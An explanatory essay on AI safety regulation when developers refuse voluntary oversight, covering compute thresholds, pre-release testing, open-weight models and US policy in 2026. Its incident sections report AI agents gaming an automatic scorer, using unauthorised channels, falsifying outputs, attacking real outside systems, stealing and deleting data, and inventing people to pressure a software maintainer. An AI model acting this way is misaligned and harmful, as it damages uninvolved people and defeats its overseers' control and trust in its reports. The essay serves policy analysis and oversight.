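# Regulating AI when the most dangerous developers will not cooperate

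## The argument and the terms it needs

AI safety regulation is the rules, tests and inspections governments use to try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some of it is a mandatory regime, in which the law imposes oversight and punishes refusal. Much of it, especially in the United States, is a voluntary regime, which a developer can decline or leave without breaking the law. A long-standing worry about voluntary regimes is the non-cooperative developer, meaning a company, group or state that builds AI and refuses, evades or falls outside the oversight.

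Suppose a government offers to test new AI models before their developers release them. Six companies accept. Each hands over its next model a few weeks early so that government specialists can look for dangerous abilities, and then repairs some of what they find. A seventh developer does not reply. It might be a firm that dislikes paperwork or a laboratory working for a foreign army, and the government cannot easily tell which from its silence. The government has learned a good deal about the six companies that accepted, but nothing new about the seventh developer.

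The US government came close to this situation in 2026. By June, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had all agreed to share models with it for testing. Meta was the only major American developer that had not, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026), which drew on New York Times reporting. Meta replied that it hoped to sign soon. It was a mild holdout, since officials knew who it was, could contact it, and had seen it launch its Muse Spark model in April. The worry is about developers that officials cannot identify or contact, and whose models they have not seen launched.

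1. The greatest danger comes from developers who are secretive or refuse to cooperate.
2. A regime limited to the willing does not bind them.
3. Nobody can find them.
4. If somebody does find them, nobody can stop them.

Therefore regulation limited to the willing fails where it matters most.

A voluntary regime, almost by definition, cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound", as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), an article by a researcher at New York University, puts it. The article applies this to reckless laboratories and ones under a foreign adversary's control, but also to a laboratory that cooperates today and changes its mind later. Because the group of non-cooperative developers can change, a full list of signatories this year is weak evidence about who will cooperate next year.

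The claim that the most dangerous developers are the ones who will not cooperate is an empirical guess that could easily be wrong. The companies that accept testing build some of the world's most capable models, and a cooperative developer can still make a dangerous mistake.

If both claims hold, a voluntary regime has a gap. Closing it by other means requires an authority to find dangerous projects and stop them. The argument is stronger than it may look, because its defender needs to show only that one of these steps fails. Let *p* be the chance that an authority discovers a dangerous project in time, and *s* the chance that it can then stop the project. The chance that the project is not stopped is then 1 − *ps*. If both chances are 50%, three in four projects go unstopped; if both are 90%, about one in five do. These numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out developers who never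 start because they expect to be caught. Read literally, the argument implies that *p* or *s* is zero. The true values surely differ between a start-up in California and a ministry in a nuclear-armed state, and much of the disagreement is about how much they differ.

### Models, computing power and chips

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the software that runs them. During training, a computer runs the model on text or other data, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors, repeating this many billions of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions.

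Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model of the usual design as six operations per parameter for each token of training data, where a token is a word or piece of a word. This gives *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *C* is compute, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, ten thousand times as much.

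A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or of hardware, above which legal duties begin. Belfield describes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as the figure that had emerged as a standard by 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, used a threshold of this kind. Lawmakers would rather regulate dangerous abilities directly, but Belfield explains that people often learn what a model can do only after it is trained, whereas a developer can work out the compute beforehand. Compute is only a rough proxy for those abilities, so the model in the example above can fall just below the threshold without differing in any important way from one just above it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and want policymakers to be able to replace the measure as well as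 the number.

Training on this scale needs specialised AI chips. The best known is Nvidia's H100, which performs very roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision common in training. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents; a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Running at 40% of their top speed, a reasonable figure for a large run, 30,000 H100s would take a little over three months to reach a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Those chips alone draw about 21 megawatts. They sit in a data centre, a building or campus with the power supply, cooling and networking that thousands of computers need to work as one.

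The scale of the most advanced training runs could make a hidden developer easier to find. Belfield projected that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP might be possible by 2030, and that it would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Few organisations could pay for that, and fewer could conceal it. The supply chain is also narrow. At many of its steps, only one to three companies in the world can do the work, while the controlled goods in the nuclear trade have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Belfield acknowledges that this argument assumes AI capability will keep depending on huge, concentrated computing power. Better algorithms would weaken the argument, as would methods for spreading one training run across many distant sites.

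A frontier model is a model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Belfield identifies such models by their training compute, and Bommasani and colleagues by what they can do. A model can be at the frontier in ability but far below the compute threshold. In March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues included Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, among their examples. By the six-operations rule, it would need more than 500 trillion tokens of data to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, many times what developers were using. Their list also included models from DeepSeek and Tencent, two more Chinese companies, which an American testing offer may never reach.

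The last distinction is how developers release their models. Many companies keep the weights on their own computers and let customers use the model over the internet, so the company can watch for misuse, add safeguards or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published, so only a test done before release can keep a dangerous model from the public.

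### What testing before release involves

The US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In pre-release testing, a developer gives such a body access to a model before its public release, and evaluators try to find out what harm the model could help someone do. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 statement from the agency that houses CAISI, says that developers often supply versions with weakened or removed safeguards. This makes sense because evaluators learn little about whether a model can write an attack program if it refuses to try. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That count doesn't show how much harm the work prevented. NIST lists "voluntary product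 improvements" among the purposes of the agreements, so a developer that dislikes a finding can presumably ignore it.

The executive order Trump signed in June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House), follows the same principle. It provides for a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them, and it rules out reading that section as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The accord on internal reviews and outside audits that AI companies signed in September is also voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

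### Three questions that people run together

The argument involves three separate questions: whether rules that cover only the developers willing to cooperate would be sufficient, whether they would be better than nothing, and whether rules for everyone would in practice bind only the willing. People confuse these questions without noticing, usually by concluding that rules are pointless because they are not sufficient.

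The four-premise argument is strongest on sufficiency. A single dangerous developer outside the regime makes the regime insufficient, however thorough the tests are for everyone inside. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to claim either that no such developer exists or that something other than the regime restrains it.

The regime could still be better than none even if the seventh developer does not cooperate. Testing the other six still catches faults in models that many people will use. It can also help against the seventh. Evaluators who have studied six frontier models have some idea of what an unseen model of similar size could do, and under the June order the government and developers would choose trusted partners to have early access, partly to strengthen critical infrastructure. A hospital network that has repaired its software is safer from every attacker, including one whose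 model no official has seen. Developers also have a selfish reason to cooperate. According to an analysis in Lawfare, leading laboratories have good reason to fear a headline linking a wave of cyberattacks to a company that skipped federal testing. This seems right for companies with a public name to protect, but it does not apply to a developer that works in secret.

A voluntary regime could still be worse than nothing. The public might take six good results as proof that the whole industry is safe, or the cost of cooperating might shift business to developers who stay out. Whether these harms make the regime worse than nothing depends on their size, which requires evidence beyond the fact that the regime has a gap.

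The question about rules for everyone concerns mandatory regimes. Even if voluntary testing misses the worst developers, it doesn't follow that a law would miss them too. That is a separate claim, and people have long made it in other debates.

### "Only the law-abiding obey the law"

According to the slogan, rules burden decent people and leave the wicked untouched. This reasoning is absurd when applied to murder, because the law restrains the most determined killers least, yet nobody proposes repealing it for that reason. The law still allows police to search for the killer and a court to lock the killer up, and it gives witnesses a reason to come forward, all without the murderer's consent. The worst offenders' refusal to obey a rule would show that it does nothing about them only if nobody could catch them, or nobody could hold them once caught. These are again the claims about finding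 and stopping, and the slogan seems like an argument against law in general because it leaves them unstated.

Unlike murder law, a voluntary regime gives officials nothing to enforce when the seventh developer ignores the government's offer, because the developer has committed no offence. The June order contains both approaches. It makes testing voluntary for developers, and its next section directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Hackers often break the laws against hacking, and the order treats that as a reason for more enforcement.

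The comparison with murder law has limits, though, and they favour the pessimist. Much of murder law applies only after the victim is dead, which a society can survive because one murder does not threaten everyone. If a single hidden model could do damage on a national scale, punishing its makers afterwards would be inadequate, and the law would have to act earlier, somewhat as rules on explosives restrict who may buy the ingredients. Obeying the law against murder also puts an honest person at no disadvantage, whereas a developer who runs tests spends time and money that a cheating rival saves. And a foreign government that builds dangerous AI is beyond the reach of domestic courts. So the slogan fails as a general proof, but a narrower version may well hold for particular developers who are hard to detect or beyond the reach of any court.

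### Who uses the argument, and for what

People who agree that voluntary regimes miss the worst developers draw opposite conclusions from it. Some conclude that the rules should be binding. The Just Security article argues that the classified benchmark of models' hacking ability called for in the June order will give the government a workable test for which models need review, and that the remaining step is to require the review. Belfield goes further and would make access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on accepting oversight, with audits of the biggest data centres to check for undeclared training runs. Inspectors would then need to establish both correctness, meaning that a developer uses what it declared as it said it would, and completeness, meaning that it left nothing relevant undeclared. Some of the companies that already cooperate also want binding rules. By September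 2026 OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A company that already pays for testing has an obvious interest in making its rivals pay for it too, though the proposal may still be a good one.

Others see the same developers as a reason to avoid any rule that would slow domestic companies. If China's laboratories will not stop, they argue, American restraint only changes who gets there first. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the White House warned in 2025 that heavy regulation could undermine competitiveness with China. Just Security reports that Trump withdrew a draft of the executive order over a similar concern in May 2026, hours before the signing ceremony. The June version cut the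 government review period from 90 days to 30. The review was voluntary even in the 90-day draft, so the fear of falling behind can lead to opposition to voluntary measures as well as laws. Opposition to licensing does not always rest on concern about foreign rivals. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the order for rejecting licences, arguing that America owed its lead to innovation rather than precautionary regulation.

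Besides the four premises, the competitive version of the argument assumes that the rules would slow domestic companies by a meaningful amount, and that the lost time would matter more than whatever the rules prevent at home. Chuck Hagel, a former US defense secretary, starts from the same threat but favours regulation. The Week's *Trump vs. states* summarises his case that weak American rules on deepfakes of public officials and AI-driven phishing create easy targets for China and other hostile actors. Such rules protect people where the harm occurs, which may be worth doing even if no regulator ever learns who trained the model.

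## Who the non-cooperative developers are

The argument's first premise is about developers who are "secretive or refuse to cooperate", which covers at least four different situations. A remedy that works in one can be useless in another, and it isn't obvious that the greatest danger lies in any of them.

### Four ways of not cooperating

Some developers break no rule because no rule applies to them. They may work abroad, publish their weights where the rule covers only closed models, serve an army that the rule exempts, or stay just under a compute threshold. One example is Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM series of open-weight models. It operates openly, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public, in Hong Kong, at a valuation of $7 billion according to CAISI. The voluntary US review doesn't cover it because the review applies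 only to American developers of closed models, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump’s Safety Theater Makes No Sense*, which cites Wall Street Journal reporting. Better detection would not help with such developers. Lawmakers would have to widen the rule, and for a foreign company they would also need an agreement with its government or some leverage over what it buys and sells.

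An open refuser is a developer that is covered by the rule and publicly declines to comply. Meta looked a little like one in June, but it signed the September accord along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A clearer, hypothetical example is a large Texas company that announces it will release its next model without showing it to CAISI because it doesn't trust the government with trade secrets. Officials would know the company's name and address and could probably estimate how many chips it has, but they would lack the power to make it submit the model for testing. A law with a penalty would give them that power. Without one, the government can only persuade the company or make something it wants, such as federal contracts, depend on testing.

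A third sort of developer takes part but withholds information. A hypothetical company might submit a model for testing without mentioning that an earlier version broke into an outside network during training. The testers' report could be accurate about everything they saw and still mislead its readers. A penalty for refusing tests would not apply to this company. The law would need to require developers to report incidents, let officials inspect records, and protect employees who speak up.

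The terms of one investigation show how much control a participating company can keep. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three researchers from METR, an independent evaluation group, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, study a break-in by its AI agents. OpenAI set the dates and questions in scope, and it could remove any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the company as very forthcoming and state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flag. The same terms would have suited a company with something to hide, although OpenAI did not use them for concealment. The researchers also acknowledge that they knew a report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders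 in, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

Finally, a covert violator hides the whole project. A hypothetical firm might register a building as storage for a video-streaming business, buy chips through several shell companies and train a model there well above the legal threshold. Checking that declarations are correct would not expose the firm, because it has declared nothing. Inspectors would need to check that declarations are complete, and no penalty could matter until someone learned that the building was worth inspecting.

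The chance of discovery, *p*, and the chance of then stopping the project, *s*, vary widely across these cases. For Z.ai and the Texas company, *p* is close to 1, and the only difficulty is stopping the project. Officials know who the withholding company is but not the dangerous fact it is withholding. Only the covert violator has a low *p* almost by definition. "Nobody can find them" therefore applies to only a minority of non-cooperative developers, and the full four-premise argument holds only if the greatest danger comes from that minority.

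### Why the uncooperative might be the most dangerous

How dangerous a developer is depends on what its models can do and how well anyone controls them. Uncooperative developers seem weakest on control, especially those that publish their models' weights. UK AISI says openly releasing models with strong hacking abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The safeguards on such models are also easy to get around, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

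The models are capable enough to worry about. Software companies often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, which gives attackers a short time to study the fix and work out the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, which an ordinary criminal could afford.

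No American official sees open-weight developers' models before release, but afterwards anyone can study them more freely than a closed model, which weakens the charge that these developers lack outside scrutiny. CAISI assessed both the safeguards and the abilities of GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone could download. Openness has also helped defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July 2026 break-in. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

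The charge fits secret state projects much better. A military laboratory that builds a model for attacking computer networks would regard a tendency to refuse such work as a defect. No outsider would test the model before it was used, and perhaps none would afterwards. If such a laboratory matched the best companies, the first premise would be hard to deny.

### How far behind they are

Analysts usually measure the gap between developers in months. They score many models on the same tests, then calculate how long ago the best closed model first reached the score that the best open-weight model has now.

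Epoch AI estimates that the average lag behind the frontier since January 2026 has been four months on its general index of ability. That is a difference of 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its estimate in October 2025 was about three months. For hacking ability alone, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model. The Decoder reports that UK AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for the same kind of ability, down from six to ten. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier.

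Published estimates of the gap differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the nine with public questions, and by eight to ten months on the eight with private questions. A developer can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. That would put the true gap toward the upper end of the published estimates.

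The same figures roughly measure the gap between American and Chinese companies, because the open-weight models near the top of these comparisons are Chinese. The lead among them changes quickly. In June, GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Moonshot's Kimi K3 then outperformed it in tests by CAISI, and by October GLM-5.3 led Epoch AI's ranking. The estimates exclude models that companies keep for internal use, so the leaders' real advantage could be larger. They also exclude the covert violator, because analysts cannot score a developer that releases nothing.

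The effect of a six- or seven-month lag between closed and open-weight models depends on the danger. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing. Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag implies that open-weight models were then reaching roughly the level of closed models from that March or April. UK AISI treats the interval as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems.

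A new dangerous ability will probably appear first at a company that cooperates, and about half a year later in a model that nobody can withdraw. The later date may matter more for deliberate misuse, because that is when criminals get the ability without the safeguards. If the danger is a model doing serious damage that nobody asked for, the earlier date matters more, and the developers to watch are the ones already being tested.

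### The incidents of 2026

In the serious incidents that became public in the summer of 2026, models did things nobody had asked them to do, and these models came from companies that submit to testing. On 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own, on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. It intended each agent to work in isolation. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Judging by the agents' written reasoning, the main purpose was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

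An internal model that OpenAI had not released carried out most of this activity. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible.

Anthropic reported three incidents of its own on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and added a fourth in September. In seven test runs, four Claude models had gained access to real outside systems. The models had been told that they had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left one open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security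 company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic at first described these events as closer to operational failures than to bad conduct by the models. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It found no attempt by the models to coordinate with one another or conceal what they had done, which makes these incidents milder than OpenAI's in at least that respect.

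The British case happened during a government safety test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, though it said that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

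Flaws in the test can't fully explain this behaviour. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and some of the tasks contained errors. But in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the moment before the attack in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When its notes also contained an explicit order not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said an attack would harm real people.

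These incidents are good evidence that a cooperative developer is not necessarily a safe one. A company can also cooperate with a testing body without being careful internally. According to Basu, a New York Times investigation found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But the harm was limited, and nobody at the companies intended it. All three cases arose in hacking tests with some of the usual safeguards off. A developer that never ran such tests would have avoided these accidents, but it would have learned how its model behaves only after customers were using it.

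### What the record leaves out

This record may be misleading as a way to compare developers, because the public learns of an incident only if somebody notices and reports it, and secretive developers do not report. Suppose such a developer has ten serious incidents in a year, each with an independent 5% chance of becoming public. Its public record will be clean about 60% of the time, since 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60. A developer with no incidents would also have a clean record, so seeing one should raise the odds of "no incidents" over "ten incidents" by a factor of only about 1.7. If each incident had a 50% chance of becoming public, a clean record would raise those odds by a factor of about a thousand.

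Even a company that is trying to find its incidents can miss them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs but overlooked a set of records containing a break-in from January. It found the break-in only in August, while gathering material for METR. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. A developer with less money or less curiosity would presumably still not know about the January break-in.

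The records can also be unreliable. Greenblatt reports that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent records in OpenAI's case contained output that the agents had deliberately falsified, though the examples were small tests and easy to spot. The agreed scope also left out earlier unsanctioned message boards that agents had used in training since May, and a compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued past 13 July. OpenAI itself disclosed both in a conference presentation. Platformer points out that nothing required the company to publish so much detail. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so the well-known cases are only part of what even cooperative developers have found.

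Some incidents become known even if the developer wants to hide them. Hugging Face noticed that it was under attack, and a maintainer in any other country would have had the same chance as the British one to reject bad code. But a victim can often detect a break-in without being able to tell whose model was responsible. OpenAI admitted that the model was its own, which a covert developer would not do.

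The 2026 incident record shows that companies inside the testing regime can lose control of their models, but it gives almost no information about whether developers outside it do so more or less often. A secret laboratory may be more dangerous, though the case for that has to rest on its likely abilities and motives.

### What a hidden project would need

Those likely abilities depend heavily on resources. The 30,000 H100s in the earlier example of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run would cost $750 million at an assumed $25,000 each. A run ten times as large, also finished in about three months, would need 300,000 chips, which draw about 210 megawatts before cooling. A developer willing to take a year could finish the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run at a smaller site, with about 8,000 chips using less than 6 megawatts, but the leading companies would have had that year to advance. Failed experiments and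 smaller trial runs need computing power too, so these are minimum figures.

The number of staff needed is harder to estimate. A project at this scale needs people who can keep thousands of chips working together, prepare very large datasets and recognise when a training run is going wrong. Most people with recent experience of this work are employed by a small number of known companies. A state can recruit them under secrecy laws, but a private firm that wants to keep its project secret has to hire them without making their former colleagues suspicious.

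Few actors have the chips, power and staff to train a frontier model in secret. The biggest cloud companies have the chips and power, and their capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The leading AI developers have the staff and either own or rent the rest. The United States and China could each assemble a secret project using their own companies' resources, and a few other wealthy states might manage a smaller one. A start-up or a criminal gang starting from nothing could not plausibly do so.

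A non-cooperative developer could instead start from someone else's model. If a group downloaded an open-weight model with 500 billion parameters and trained it further on 10 billion tokens of its own data, the training would take 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. 128 H100s could do this in about a week while drawing some 90 kilowatts, roughly the average use of 75 American homes. Running a finished model can take even less hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

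This arithmetic suggests two kinds of hidden developer. A small group can work unnoticed in an ordinary office, with models that are some months behind the leaders' and have only the safeguards the group wants. A hidden project at the frontier would almost certainly belong to a major state or to one of the companies that already cooperate.

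## Voluntary testing and the companies it reaches

Some of the companies that could hide a frontier project already cooperate with testers, so it matters how strongly the current arrangements bind them. The second premise, that a regime covering only willing developers does not bind dangerous ones, is true by definition as a statement about law. But in practice, a company may agree to testing because it wants to, because it benefits from agreeing, or because it fears what officials will do if it refuses, and these motives don't all apply to the same developers.

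### Four degrees of choice

A developer can always legally decline a voluntary test, but the consequences can be very different. The developer has a free choice if the government will treat it the same way whatever it answers. It is rewarded for agreeing if that brings something it wants, such as a federal contract or a say in who gets early access to a new model. It is threatened if officials could respond to a refusal by using some other power against it. If the law requires the test, refusing is an offence with a penalty.

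An inequality shows how these differ. Let *c* be the burden of testing on a developer, and *b* what the developer gains from testing anyway, such as free expert advice and a better reputation. Let *R* be any reward the government adds, *q* the chance that officials punish a refusal, and *L* the loss if they do. A purely self-interested developer agrees when *b* + *R* + *qL* > *c*. Under a free choice, *R* and *q* are zero. A legal duty usually makes *q* larger and lets the developer know *L* in advance. For a covert developer, *q* is close to zero even under a legal duty, because officials can't punish a refusal they don't know about. A covert developer also can't collect *R* without revealing itself.

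The American and British arrangements since 2023 cover the whole range.

| Arrangement | Developers | Degree of choice |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Leading AI companies | Free |
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 to January 2025 | Developers of the largest models | Legal duty to test and report |
| US testing agreements, from 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic, then Google, Microsoft and xAI from May 2026 | Free on paper, with some fear of legislation |
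| UK AISI testing | Developers that agree, including OpenAI and Anthropic | Free under British rules, but open to American pressure |
| June 2026 order and August framework | American makers of closed models | Rewarded, and arguably threatened since 12 June |
| Export controls, June 2026 | Anthropic | Legal duty |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Free, with a hint of later law |

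### From pledges to testing agreements

In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would do safety research, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and "red-team" their models (have people attack them to find weaknesses) before release. That October President Biden issued an executive order imposing testing and reporting requirements on developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, returning the United States to voluntary commitments after about fifteen months of something close to a mandatory regime.

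The testing body began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to it since 2024. The Trump administration kept the body but renamed it CAISI and moved its focus from safety research to standards and national security. By the time Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to fit Trump's AI policy.

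Companies can leave these agreements at any time, according to The Next Web. CAISI can't demand documents, and it can't delay or block a release. If a company found a dangerous ability in its own model, it could legally keep the model from CAISI and release it anyway. The office has fewer than 200 staff, and it competes for them with the companies it tests. Collin Burns left Anthropic and gave up valuable stock to become CAISI's director, but the White House pushed Burns out after four days, reportedly because of the connection to Anthropic.

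It isn't clear how freely the three new companies signed. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and several draft bills would have given CAISI permanent legal powers. The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Next Web suggests that the other companies signed partly to show they would cooperate before anyone forced them to. That is an outsider's interpretation, but a plausible one.

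### The June order and the unpublished framework

Trump's June order made the voluntary approach more formal. Under the text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. But the NSA can't test an unreleased model it doesn't have, so in practice the developer has to come forward. Because the definition concerns only hacking, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at attacking computers would presumably fall outside it, although CAISI looks for that danger under its separate agreements.

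Some industry officials had pushed for a 14-day government review instead of the 30 days in the signed order, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The public may wait longer than 30 days because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the period ends when the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners".

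Developers that take part get to help choose those partners. This is a reward because early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable to a bank or a power company, and the developer may want to offer it to its best customers. A&O Shearman's legal summary, *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, notes that the order contains no criteria for the choice. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that by August about 100 organisations had access and officials had still not published any criteria. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), denies that the administration is "in the business of picking winners and losers", but an official list of who gets the best models first looks a lot like picking winners.

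*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials completed the detailed framework by its deadline at the start of August. They briefed industry leaders in private and declined to publish it, so outsiders know only from press reports that it is limited to American makers of closed models. Gizmodo guesses that officials exempted open models because they expect other developers to fix the flaws as a model spreads.

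That reasoning works for ordinary bugs but doesn't work well for a model that is good at breaking into computers, because a criminal who has downloaded the weights has no reason to remove that ability. If the reports are right, the framework leaves out the developers whose models would be most useful to test before release, since they can't withdraw a model afterwards.

De Mooy accepts that some review before release is reasonable and objects mainly to the secrecy. For decades, export rules have set public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A company could tell whether a rule applied to it without learning how officials would test its product. De Mooy proposes the same approach for AI and would let a developer release its model by default when the review period ends, unless officials invoked a specific legal power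 to stop it.

The secrecy also weakens the voluntary regime. Fear of bad headlines pushes a company to accept testing only if outsiders can find out that it refused. Because the framework is unpublished, they can't easily tell whether a developer declined testing or was never covered. De Mooy adds that days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

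### Nineteen days in June

The Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, calls the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the models for Americans too, presumably because an online service can't reliably tell which users are foreign. The shutdown lasted 19 days by De Mooy's count, and customers discovered without warning that a government decision could cut off their access to a supplier.

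On 26 June, two weeks into the shutdown, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of the public. The company said the government had asked it to, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Critics with different politics concluded that the government had created a licensing system without admitting it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the programme voluntary "in name only". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes an involuntary preapproval regime. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*,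 2026). In October Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, repeated the licensing charge in the headline of a Lawfare piece, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), so both of these well-known statements of it are his.

The charge seems mostly right about the effect, but less certain about the cause. Conner argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other frontier developer. OpenAI must have noticed. But OpenAI also had a contract to supply AI for the Defense Department's classified systems, and might have agreed in order to please a large customer. Still, Altman's remark shows that the company would have preferred an open launch, so it is hard to call the decision a free choice.

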